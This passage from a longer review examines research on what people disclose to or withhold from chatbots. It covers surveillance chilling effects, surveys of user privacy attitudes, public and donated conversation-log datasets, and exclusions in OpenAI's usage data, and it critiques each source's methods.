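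Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms. Raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. The study compared searches in the United States and its ten largest trading partners throughout 2013, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 percent after the disclosures about NSA surveillance that year.

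Some news coverage made the drop in searches for sensitive terms sound much bigger than it was. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration." It accepted a small but definite change, since searches for the sensitive terms fell slightly while searches overall kept growing.

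The online magazine Priceonomics reports that Americans did not search less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment." This suggests that they were avoiding subjects that might interest the agency in the news, rather than reacting to a general loss of privacy. Users abroad did search less for personally sensitive terms, which is harder to explain because the news concerned the same agency.

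The two studies differ on how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says that, by Penney's account, the dip in Google searches ended after a few months. For Wikipedia, Penney found both an immediate drop and a change in the long-term trend.

The evidence for a lasting effect on Wikipedia is weaker than the evidence for the immediate one. The Signpost points out that the data counted only visits from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move would not produce a sudden drop in June 2013, but it could easily produce a long decline afterward. We can be fairly confident that some people avoided some topics for a while, but much less confident that they were still doing so a year later.

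Neither study measured truthfulness or had users describe themselves. Both counted page views or searches, which don't show whether someone gave up on a question or looked for the answer elsewhere. The closest equivalent in a chatbot's logs would be a missing conversation rather than one containing false statements.

### Saying a milder version

People who expect surveillance may also tone down what they say. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, explored this with a mathematical model. Each person wants to express a certain amount of dissent, from 0 to 1, and dislikes holding back. An authority is more likely to notice strong dissent than mild dissent, and in one version of the model it also punishes strong dissent more heavily. If it tolerates no dissent at all, the most that a person will express is

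*a* = (*β* − *νψ*) / (2(1 − *ν*)*ψ*),

where *β* is the person's boldness, *ν* the level of surveillance and *ψ* the severity of punishment. The formula applies when surveillance is imperfect and *β* is greater than *νψ*.

With a boldness of 1 and a severity of 2, raising surveillance from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers this maximum from 0.19 to 0.08. Someone who only wanted to express 0.05 is unaffected, while someone who wanted to express 0.5 still speaks but gives a much milder version of what she thinks. Anyone who reads the messages will see many mild complaints and may conclude that nobody is very angry.

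This is a theory, not evidence, and few chatbot users fear government punishment. But Daymude and colleagues cite a study that found several kinds of self-censorship among Twitter users in Hong Kong after a new national security law. Users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political topics. When the stakes are high enough, people may remove what they have already said, so a platform's records of the past can become less complete too.

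### Would people let a chatbot study keep their words?

For *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026) recruited 196 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed the answers of the 157 who passed checks for careless responding. Each person read descriptions of 12 imaginary studies in which they would talk to a language model about either medical advice or movie recommendations, and said whether they would take part. The descriptions also varied in how anonymous the data would be, how long the researchers would keep the data, who could use it, whether it would be used to train the model, whether the researchers would ask or tell participants about later uses, and whether the model came from OpenAI or a federal agency. These seven features,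 including the topic, made 864 possible combinations. Overall, people said yes 61.4 percent of the time.

Anonymity affected people's willingness far more than any other factor. Its test statistic was 270, compared with 34 for the topic, 19 for consent to later uses, 8 for retention and 7 for training. People were least willing when the researchers would link the conversation to their name and email address, and most willing when nobody could trace it back to them.

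People were less willing to share their data if it would be kept indefinitely rather than for two months, but keeping it for four years instead of two months made no significant difference. They also wanted to be told about later uses of their data, and notification alone raised their willingness about as much as a right to refuse.

Alzughbi and colleagues found no significant overall effect of broader data access on willingness to take part (*p* = 0.33), although their abstract says it made people less willing. Letting other researchers and companies use the data made people less willing when someone might be able to identify them, but more willing when the data were fully anonymous.

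Perhaps most surprisingly, people were more willing when the conversations would train the model to "tailor its responses to your specific needs." Training to make the model more accurate in general had no significant effect on willingness, though people found such studies more useful and more appropriate than studies without training.

The wording may explain part of this. The personalization description offered people something in return. The alternative said that the data would *not* improve the model, "but" that the researchers could reuse them for other purposes. A reader might well find that more suspicious than a plain statement about training. No description promised that the data would be used only for the original study, so we can't tell how training compares with no reuse at all.

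Still, there is no sign that the prospect of training drove people away. Similarly, most participants in one of Treiman and colleagues' experiments let their choices train an AI for future participants. People may object less to training than to exposure because they see training as a machine learning from everyone, not a person reading about them. However, the choices in Alzughbi and colleagues' study were hypothetical and came from people who already take part in research for pay. They also concern whether people would join a study, not what they would say in it.

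### A warning before the message goes out

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed what ten computer science students typed into a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The students did tasks such as summarizing emails and searching a housing contract, using materials that contained names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other personal details. The researchers asked the students to treat the data as real or as their own, and did not mention that the study was about privacy.

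In the first session, the students used the ordinary interface. Eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the settings that switched off training or the chatbot's memory. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. It highlighted the details and gave students the option to disguise them, along with shortcuts to the two settings. Eight students disguised some or all of the highlighted items. Four also began to cut sensitive details from their messages before the panel could flag them.

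This is a large change, but the warning also marked particular words and offered a button to remove them, which is much more than telling people about reuse. Every student used the plain interface first, so practice could account for some of the difference. The secrets belonged to invented people, so the study can't show whether people would hide their own secrets, such as a drinking problem.

By design, the panel did not flag some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers and insurance IDs. Only one student looked for these and removed them. Four others noticed such details or realized that the panel might have missed some, but left them in. People may assume that whatever a warning system doesn't flag is safe to send.

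People were again divided over training, with four students opting out and five leaving it on. One of the five first said she would opt out but changed her mind after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. Some treated opting out and disguising details as substitutes. One student stopped disguising details once he had opted out, because he trusted the company's promise. Another left training on because he had already removed most of the important information. An opt-out can therefore make people more forthcoming, but the company then can't train on what they say.

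To learn how notices affect candor, researchers would need to randomly assign different terms, such as "we delete this chat in 30 days" or "our staff may read this chat," to people discussing their own problems, then check their messages against independently known information. The studies by Alzughbi and colleagues and by Nezhad and colleagues instead measured willingness to take part and the removal of identifying details, both of which can change while people remain just as truthful about everything else.

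How people protect themselves also affects what a company can learn from the log. The panel let students replace a detail with a label such as "[SSN]," make it vaguer or swap it for a fake one. A label shows the company that something is missing, but a fake detail, like Maya's "two glasses," looks the same as a true one.

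## What chatbot users say they share and hold back

Only chatbot users know what they left out of their logs, so researchers have asked them directly what they share and what they hold back. In these surveys, people say they are much more reluctant to share facts that could identify them or help a thief than many facts that might embarrass them.

### Card numbers and secrets

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited participants through Prolific without telling them in advance that the survey was about privacy. Participants imagined that each of 12 kinds of information was relevant to what they were asking a chatbot, then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to share it.

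In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen gave 267 users in the United States a list of types of personal information and asked which ones they were "most hesitant to share" with chatbots. Users could choose as many as they liked.

| Information | UK: "not at all willing" to share | US: "most hesitant" to share |
|---|---|---|
| Banking details or card number | 93.4% | 94.8% |
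| Contact details | 65.9% | 82.8% (phone), 80.5% (postal address) |
| Health | 20.9% | 70.0% |
| Money | 28.4% (budget and purchases) | 28.8% (income) |
| Religion and politics | 16.6% | 18.7% (religion), 28.5% (politics) |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 18.7% |

The surveys differ most on health. Part of the gap comes from how the table counts answers, since another 31.7 percent of the UK group chose the second-lowest rating for health. The wording probably explains much of the rest. When Malki and colleagues piloted their survey, people found it hard to rate their willingness to share information without knowing why a chatbot would need it, so the final version told them to assume it was relevant. The American survey had no such instruction. This could affect the answers because someone who would never volunteer her medical history may still describe a rash to find out what it is.

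Sexual orientation comes at or near the bottom of both columns, but most people are straight and reveal little by saying so. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about the few people who keep theirs secret. "Health" is just as broad, covering both hay fever and a nightly bottle of wine. Maya could truthfully say in a survey that she is willing to discuss her health with ChatGPT and still leave out the driving.

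Gumusel and colleagues also asked which favorites people were most hesitant to share. Of those asked, 35.3 percent picked "favorite family member" and 5.3 percent picked "favorite snack," which suggests that people are more hesitant to share details about relationships than their tastes. The paper concludes the opposite because it treats these figures as the shares of people willing to disclose each item. The UK survey similarly found that 32.7 percent were not at all willing to share details of their personal life and relationships, compared with 5.7 percent for personality and interests.

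Asking people what they have already shared avoids some of the problems with asking about imaginary situations. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *“AI is from the devil.”*, asked people how often, from "never" to "usually," they had shared ten kinds of information with chatbots, including names and contact details, passwords, location, wealth, religion, political views and criminal records. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PRIVACYSIM*, used the answers of 200 of these people to test whether language models can predict privacy choices, and they reproduce the question in full.

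Respondents were told to consider only occasions when the information would have been relevant, but also to answer "I never shared" if they had never shared that type of information in any context. A person with no criminal record and a person hiding a conviction would both give that answer. High rates of "never" for criminal records or religion could therefore mean that people withhold these things, or that they have nothing to tell or no reason to mention them.

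### Telling ChatGPT about an illness

Kelly, White and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Key Drivers*, asked 216 Australians how likely they would be to give ChatGPT their health information in four imaginary situations, two about physical health and two about mental health. Only one situation in each pair included identifying details, such as a name and age. Many participants were psychology students, and the average age was 26.5.

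On a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely"), people averaged 3.45 without the identifying details and 2.59 with them. Kelly and colleagues call the second condition "high disclosure," but it meant attaching a name to a problem, not revealing a more serious one. By topic, the averages were 3.20 for physical health and 2.84 for mental health.

This second difference is hard to interpret because the two questions differed in more than their subject. One asked about uploading a "physical health report" to identify options for recovery, and the other about uploading "mental health information" to understand what one was experiencing. People may find it more natural to upload a report than to describe how they feel.

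The low scores overall may have reasons other than a wish to hide things. More than 80 percent of people said they had someone or something else to ask, most often a doctor or a friend, partner or family member. Everyone had also just read that ChatGPT stores what people enter to train future versions. This may have put some of them off, but the study had no comparison group that didn't see the warning.

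Kelly and colleagues worry that reluctance like this will leave AI companies short of health data, especially on mental health. Whether it does depends on what people hold back. A model can learn as much about depression from an anonymous account as from a signed one, though a missing age might matter. The loss would be far greater if depressed people never described their symptoms.

Some people turn to AI with sensitive subjects, such as sexually transmitted infections, because they want to conceal them from humans, according to work by Nadarzynski and colleagues that Kelly and colleagues cite. Kelly and colleagues also cite a study of 89 South Koreans in which a therapy chatbot's empathic replies encouraged people to talk about their mental health.

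The same person can seek privacy both from other people and from the chatbot. Flemings and Annavaram reproduce the answers of one participant in a Chinese survey about healthcare chatbots. The participant gave "Protecting privacy (don't have to tell anyone)" as one reason for using a chatbot. When asked whether they had given it any personal information, such as their age, the participant said no, citing privacy concerns.

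### What people think deleting and opting out do

Malki and colleagues showed their participants mock-ups of a chatbot's settings and asked what each one did. Fifty-four percent knew that opting out of training stops a company from using their chats in future but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Another 36 percent thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them. The remaining 10 percent thought the company would keep training on their data regardless. They were generally too pessimistic, but when ChatGPT users rate a reply, they do let OpenAI train on that conversation even if they have opted out.

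Beliefs about deletion were similar. About 88 percent expected a deleted chat to be permanently gone at once or within days, while OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days and sometimes longer. Forty-three percent expected the model to lose whatever it had learned from the chat just as quickly, but a company can delete a chat from its servers without changing a model that has already trained on it. Researchers are working on ways to remove what a model has learned from particular data, but Malki and colleagues found no widespread commercial use of them.

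Most of these mistakes make chatbots seem safer than they are. Someone who believes she can withdraw what she has typed may well share more, although Malki and colleagues did not test whether people with mistaken beliefs shared more.

Deleting chats was also the most common of the eight protective steps in the survey. About 31 percent had done it, 27 percent had removed sensitive information from a message, and only 7 percent had opted out of training. This order makes more sense if some people were hiding their chats from someone they know, because deleting a conversation protects Maya much better against her husband than against OpenAI.

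Malki and colleagues asked about ten privacy scenarios, involving company staff, the police, advertisers, credit agencies and hackers, among others. None involved a partner picking up an unlocked phone or a relative using the same account. People who worry about this may avoid a subject, or phrase it so that it looks harmless in the list of past chats. We can't estimate from this survey how common that is.

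### Why worried people keep typing

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). About 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails but below text messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents tended to agree that they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations (an average of 63.6) and to doubt that chats with such bots would stay private (40.0). Yet 47 percent had discussed their health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 27 percent their mental health.

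Researchers call this kind of gap between concern and behavior the privacy paradox. Part of it isn't paradoxical, because people who call a conversation sensitive mostly mean that they care who else sees it, and they can care about that and still have the conversation. People in the survey considered text messages even more sensitive, and presumably they still send them.

Tran and colleagues tested that view with an experiment inside the survey. Each participant read 30 short descriptions of someone obtaining their ChatGPT conversations and rated how appropriate each case was. The descriptions randomly varied who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose and on what subject. They also varied whether the user had been asked for consent, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed.

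Only those last three safeguards made a significant difference to the ratings of appropriateness or concern, and the differences were small. When a US hospital received chats to improve people's experience with AI, the statistical model predicted mild disapproval even with all three safeguards in place (an approval score of 41 out of 100). The predicted score fell to 34 if the user was not even told about the collection and the other two safeguards were missing too.

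Tran and colleagues found no significant effect of the recipient or the purpose on these ratings. In particular, people did not object more to training future models than to improving the user experience. They may have been judging the general idea of someone obtaining their chats, or may have stopped noticing the details after reading so many similar descriptions. Flemings and Annavaram, who reused the ratings, nevertheless describe them as varying sharply with both recipient and purpose.

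Judging by Tran and colleagues' other results, people probably do care about privacy even though they talk freely to chatbots. They were fairly willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personal replies (62.9 out of 100), but not to their email (16.6) or their device (21.4). Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 24.7.

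People seem fairly indifferent to companies training models on their chats. In the UK survey, 9 percent were quite or very concerned about this, compared with 25 percent for staff reading chats, 59 percent for a company selling predictions about people's finances to credit agencies, and 63 percent for a leak of chats and email addresses. Few people opted out of training, and it was also the scenario that worried them least. This agrees with the experiments on data reuse, where people minded being identifiable much more than they minded training.

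Ignorance explains more of the inaction. Only 29 percent of Malki and colleagues' participants had known they could opt out. In a larger survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) questioned a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and also found that many did not know how companies use their data or that they could opt out.

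Of the 61 people in Malki and colleagues' survey who knew about the opt-out, most had not used it. Flemings and Annavaram describe similar behavior in a survey about chatbots in group chats. People who knew how much the bots could access typically kept using them because they were useful. Better information might still change some minds. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants thought "training" only meant improving an app, and didn't realize that a model can memorize what people type and sometimes repeat it.

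Other users have given up on privacy. One participant in the UK survey said that even if you avoid the app, "you're still hoovered up as a data point." Another justified sharing by saying that their data was already all over the internet. Of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions, 14 expressed this kind of cynicism or distrust. The real number is probably higher, because the count includes only people who brought it up themselves.

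Distrust left some participants resigned, but it made others more careful about what they typed, so it could produce both people who tell a chatbot everything and people who tell it very little. A resigned user who leaves training on also looks the same as one who doesn't mind it. Researchers could tell them apart by offering both kinds of user a protection they have good reason to trust and seeing who takes it.

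A simpler explanation is that people share what gets them a better answer. It accounts for *which* things they share better than the explanations above do. A card number rarely improves a chatbot's advice, while a symptom often does. Six participants in the UK survey said that removing personal details made the replies less relevant, and one complained that "the responses I get back are too generic." *“It’s a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, a study that included interviews with 19 users, likewise found that they constantly had to trade privacy against usefulness and convenience. If this is right, Maya mentions the wine because she wants help cutting down, and leaves out the driving because she doesn't see how it would change the advice.

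Flemings and Annavaram tried to measure how well stated attitudes predict privacy choices. They gave language models some of the survey answers of 1,000 people and had the models predict the rest. The best model got 40.4 percent right when given a person's privacy attitudes and previous experience with AI. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, which the researchers attribute to the privacy paradox.

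That conclusion goes too far. Only one of the five surveys they used, by Zufferey and colleagues, asked mainly about what people had actually shared. The others asked about opinions or imaginary situations, including one set in 2049. So the models were mostly using some stated attitudes to predict others, and they may have failed simply because they were bad at the task.

### Who answers, and what they remember

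People who hold back from chatbots may also be less likely to answer surveys. Suppose that 40 of every 100 chatbot users hide something important from chatbots. If half of those 40 answer a survey, along with three quarters of the other 60, then 20 of the 65 respondents will be people who withhold. The survey will therefore show 31 percent instead of 40, even if everyone answers truthfully.

For the American survey, Gumusel and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and acquaintances. They avoided mentioning privacy in the invitation, but the consent form explained that the study was about it. Of the 311 people who responded, 12 refused consent and 29 left before the end. We don't know why they left, but some of them may have been the most private people in the sample.

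A representative sample may not fix the problem. Grosse and Ebert also recruited through Prolific, and a sample of its paid participants can match the population on traits such as age and sex but still include too few people who dislike telling strangers about themselves.

Those who do answer may misremember or shade their answers to look better. Tran and colleagues note that their participants reported much less sexual roleplay with chatbots than studies of real conversations have found, though those studies covered different users. In the UK survey, 23.7 percent said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use, but Malki and colleagues cite another UK study in which fewer than 1 percent of people clicked on privacy policies. Regular chatbot users may read policies more often than most people, and some may have counted a help page as a policy, but some very likely exaggerated.

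The same may be true of the 27 percent who said they had removed sensitive information from their messages. People who like to seem careful would push that figure up, while missing people who avoid surveys would push it down. Without seeing the messages, we can't tell which error is larger.

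## What conversation logs contain and whom they leave out

Conversation logs record what chatbot users typed, while surveys depend on what users remember and are willing to admit. But researchers can study only the logs that users or companies let them see.

### Free access in return for consent

WildChat, the best-known public collection, contains conversations from people who got free use of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for their data. They didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement that set out how the researchers would collect, use and share their conversations. The 2024 release included about a million conversations, along with each user's country and a coded version of their IP address.

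LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, is about the same size and came from a website where people could try and compare chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) argues that such collections contain too many technically minded users, because people had to seek out an unusual site to be included.

Most of these early conversations are with models that few people use now, but newer collections exist. WildChat has grown to 4.7 million conversations. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a release from compar:IA, a French site where visitors see two chatbots' answers side by side. That release contains 410,016 conversations up to May 2026.

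Not all of these conversations come from people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge late surges in WildChat's traffic to what look like automated programs, which repeatedly sent the same templates for tasks such as translation. The paper excluded 3,099 IP addresses that looked shared or sent implausibly many messages, which removed 677,000 conversations. In the compar:IA data, 119 automated identifiers accounted for 13,886 conversations. Anyone who counts topics without removing this traffic may mistake one person's script for the interests of thousands of people.

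Researchers disagree about how the consent agreement affects what WildChat users type. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that people may behave differently because they know others will read their conversations. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Trust No Bot* that the site attracts sensitive and forbidden requests because people can use it to hide their activity and avoid an OpenAI ban.

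Both could be right. The agreement may drive away people who dislike publicity, while the lack of an account may attract people who, like those in Alzughbi and colleagues' experiment, care most about staying anonymous. ChatGPT roughly reverses these conditions, since users usually have an account but the public can't see their chats. A user like Maya might therefore describe her drinking on one service but not the other, and we can't predict which from the amount of sensitive material in WildChat.

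### Chats that people hand over later

Researchers can avoid influencing what people type by asking them for conversations they have already had. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific and had them request their chat histories under European data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of their data. The participants donated 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. They received $5 for the conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files.

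Roy Chowdhury and Garimella similarly collected 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported from ChatGPT. They recruited the participants through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of WildChat's most active users. The donors exchanged an average of 6.0 pairs of messages per conversation, compared with 2.6 for the WildChat users. This fits the idea that people talk more freely when they don't expect an audience. The difference could also arise if people use ChatGPT as their regular assistant and WildChat for quick one-off requests.

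With donated logs, the problem is which records researchers receive rather than what people type. Someone whose chat history is full of secrets is less likely to sell it for a few dollars. A willing donor can delete the worst chats before requesting a copy, and researchers wouldn't notice that they were missing. Karnam and colleagues also required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT and decided not to trust it.

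Other collections consist of chats that users shared by link or through a browser extension. Tran and colleagues report that one of them, ShareGPT, was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other identifying details. People share a chat because they want someone to see it, so these collections overrepresent useful, funny or impressive conversations.

Cleaning the logs to protect privacy removes still more. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of chats from several chatbots, leaves out messages with leftover personal data and whole conversations in languages that its privacy tools can't handle. Before uploading anything, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors ran a program on their own computers that deleted names and contact details. These protections are sensible, but they make the published logs less revealing than the original conversations, so researchers who find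 few personal details in a cleaned collection can conclude little about how much its users disclosed.

### Counting personal details

*Trust No Bot*, by Mireshghallah and colleagues, sampled 5,000 English-language WildChat conversations, taking no more than one per IP address. A commercial Microsoft program that looks for identifying details found some in more than 70 percent of the queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove such details.

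That figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of users disclosed something about themselves. Most of the identifying details were names of people and organizations, and WildChat users often asked for stories, which often contain invented names. The program also found identifying details in 48 percent of translation requests, where the text may well have been somebody else's letter.

The team then had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics that such programs miss. Almost 15 percent of queries mentioned one, such as drug use or sexual preferences. To check its labels, the researchers read 20 of the conversations GPT-4 had assigned to each topic. They dropped one topic because too many of its labels were wrong. For the remaining topics, an average of 87 percent of the labels were right.

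This check can find conversations that GPT-4 wrongly labeled as concerning healthcare, but not those it missed. GPT-4 applied the label to 4.1 percent of the conversations, or about 205. If 87 percent of those labels are right, about 178 of the conversations concern healthcare. If GPT-4 also missed 200 healthcare conversations among the other 4,795, the true share would be 7.6 percent. To count the missed conversations, the researchers would have had to read some that GPT-4 had not labeled as healthcare.

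In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues did check for misses. In August 2025 they collected ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that people had shared by link and that search engines and web archives had picked up. Many users probably hadn't realized this could happen, and the companies began removing the links from search results after a public backlash. The researchers used pattern matching and a language model to look for private data in what users had typed, and found some in 8.1 percent of 100,342 conversations.

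Three privacy experts also read 200 of the conversations and found, by majority vote, private data in 100. The automated system caught 69 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was therefore 0.83, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 0.69.

We can't use these error rates to work out the true rate from the 8.1 percent. If the system wrongly flagged 14 percent of clean chats and correctly flagged 69 percent of the rest, it would have flagged at least 14 percent of any collection, but it flagged only 8.1 percent of this one. The test sample must therefore have differed from the full collection in some way that affected the errors.

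The system was also unreliable at classifying the data it found. Location was the largest category, at about 39 percent of cases. In the test, the system and one expert each found location data in 24 chats, while the other two experts found it in seven and four, so even trained people disagreed about when the name of a city counts as private.

Mollaeefar and colleagues call 8.1 percent a lower bound, because people share only chats they think are fit for others to see. They are probably right that private chats contain more. They also left religion, politics and sexual orientation out of their categories, because people usually reveal these indirectly and researchers find them hard to judge. But 8.1 percent isn't a strict lower bound, because the collection includes an unknown number of false alarms.

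### Do people loosen up as they talk?

Mollaeefar and colleagues found that long conversations were much more likely to contain private data. They split long chats into pieces of about 15,000 characters. Of the chats with more than one piece, 20 percent contained private data. The rate was often above 30 percent for chats with more than six pieces, and often near or above 50 percent for more than twelve. They suggest that users may lose awareness of privacy as a conversation deepens.

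A simpler explanation is that longer chats give people more chances to mention something private. If each piece has the same independent chance *q* of containing private data, then a chat with *n* pieces contains some with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5 percent, this gives 30 percent for seven pieces and 49 percent for thirteen, close to what the researchers found. The percentage could therefore rise even if people stayed equally guarded throughout. Each extra piece also gives the system another chance to raise a false alarm.

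The timing of disclosures is better evidence that disclosure changes as a chat goes on. In the 407 long chats that contained private data, 60 percent of disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. If people disclosed at a steady rate, that share would be only 25 percent.

Growing trust might explain this, but so might the structure of the task, as Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge. A person who wants a letter to a landlord may spend an hour on the wording and add the address at the end. People may also end the chat once they have said what they came to say, which would put the disclosure near the end however much they trusted the chatbot. Since the 407 chats contained 1,182 cases, a few chats with long lists of addresses could account for much of the pattern.

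A short log may be missing a disclosure that would have come later. If Maya closes the window after three messages, her log contains the wine but not the driving, which she might have mentioned if she had stayed for twenty.

### Why a revealing log can still leave things out

Conversation logs record only what people said, so they can't show on their own how much people withheld. Someone whose log contains a divorce, a diagnosis and a debt may still be leaving out an affair, while a log about spreadsheets may come from someone who has withheld nothing. To measure withholding, researchers also need to know what a person could have said, as they did when they compared graduates' survey answers with university records.

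The same problem affects trends. Karnam and colleagues found that over time their donors disclosed personal data more often and disclosed more kinds of it, which they interpret as a sign of growing trust. But the donors were also using ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes. Someone who starts asking about taxes and back pain will mention her income and her health, even if she trusts ChatGPT no more than before.

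Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, used simulated people, so they could compare what each person said with that person's full profile. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation and severity of depression. One language model played the person and another played a chatbot offering support. They then had a separate model guess the profile from each conversation.

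At least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health could be inferred from 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six facts that the researchers considered most sensitive could be inferred from 45 percent. But only 33 to 41 percent of the information in each profile could be recovered from the conversations alone.

The percentages don't show how much real people withhold. The researchers told the simulated users to treat personal information as private by default and to stay vague about anything too sensitive, so the gaps partly reflect those instructions. Other gaps are harmless, since a person discussing her grief has little reason to mention which region she lives in. The team found a similar amount of disclosure overall in real counseling transcripts, but those clients were talking to human counselors.

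The study also shows that leaving out a fact doesn't always hide it. When the model inferred an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. One of its first three guesses was right 94.3 percent of the time, but three guesses can cover most or all of the possibilities when an attribute has only a few possible values. A company might therefore learn some of what its users hold back, though nearly a quarter of its first guesses would be wrong and it would not know which ones.

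### Whose messages OpenAI leaves out

AI companies hold logs far larger than any public collection. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published the best-known company study, which has the same main title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's paper. They describe their data as "a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations." According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, the study covered 1.58 million messages. Software classified the messages, and no researcher read them.

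OpenAI has continued the work in a series of data releases called Signals. Its *Download data and methodology* lists the exclusions for an early release in more detail than most accounts of the 2025 study do, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the newest data. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* and ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* describe who was left out of the 2025 study.

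| Release | Messages covered | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | Free, Plus and Pro plans, May 2024 to July 2025 | Business, Enterprise and Education accounts; users under 18; logged-out users |
| Signals, early 2026 | Consumer accounts, July 2024 to December 2025 | Enterprise messages; users who opted out of training; users who gave an age under 18; deleted conversations; deactivated or banned accounts |
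| Signals, October 2026 | Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise messages; Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |

The table does not show that OpenAI started excluding opted-out users in early 2026 or stopped in October. The releases come from the same research program, and OpenAI may have applied similar rules throughout.

Several of these exclusions remove the people and conversations that matter most for candor. Users who opt out of training are likely to worry more about privacy than others do, or to handle confidential material. Deleted conversations probably include many that people wanted to hide, and deleting was fairly common in Malki and colleagues' UK survey. Excluding banned accounts removes some of the worst misuse. The age rule works only for teenagers who admit their age, so a fifteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen stays in the sample as an adult.

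How much could the opt-outs matter? OpenAI publishes neither the share of users who opt out nor a comparison of their topics with everyone else's. But we can work out limits. If a share *o* of messages comes from opted-out users, a topic makes up a share *s* of the messages in the sample, and it makes up a share *t* of the opted-out users' messages, then its true share is

(1 − *o*)*s* + *ot*.

In the UK survey, 7 percent of users said they had opted out. If they also write 7 percent of messages, a topic that makes up 2 percent of the sample, and that they raise three times as often as other users, has a true share of only 2.3 percent. Under the same assumption, a topic that makes up 0.1 percent of the sample but 3 percent of opted-out users' messages has a true share of 0.3 percent, three times the published figure. Opt-outs are therefore unlikely to change estimates of broad topics such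 as writing or homework much, but they could easily distort estimates of rare and sensitive ones.

Deleted chats are harder to correct for than opt-outs. A company could count the accounts that have opted out and ask some of their owners what they use ChatGPT for. But deleted conversations are supposed to be gone, and the people who deleted them may not want to describe them in a survey.

The data can also change when a company changes its default privacy setting. King and colleagues report that until September 2025, Anthropic stated in its privacy policy that it would train on chats only if users had explicitly opted in. If Claude's training data became more personal after that, we couldn't tell from the data alone whether Anthropic was including more of the reserved people who had never touched the setting or users had started to say more.

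Outside researchers can't settle these questions, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic releases the conversations behind its usage reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the companies choose the categories and publish only summary statistics.

### Why the health figures differ

Different sources give very different impressions of how often people discuss their health with chatbots.

| Source | What was counted | Figure |
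|---|---|---|
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Health disclosures per 100 shared chats | 0.3 |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat conversations on healthcare | 4.1% |
| Karnam and colleagues, donated chats | Conversations on health | 10.1% |
| Karnam and colleagues, survey | Users who said they used ChatGPT for medical advice | 45% |
| Tran and colleagues | Users who said they had discussed health or wellness | 47% |

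The largest gap, between the logs and the surveys, arises mostly because the surveys report shares of people and the logs report shares of conversations. Karnam and colleagues' figures, 45 percent of people and 10.1 percent of conversations, come from the same 300 people and are compatible. If everyone had the same number of conversations, the 45 percent would need to devote only about 22 percent of theirs to health to produce the 10.1 percent.

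The lowest figure counts something narrower, because Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for a person's own health data, which excludes a general question about vaccines. The figure may also be low because people are unwilling to share links to chats about their illnesses. They would then be withholding the chats from the people they send links to, which doesn't show that they hid anything from the chatbot.

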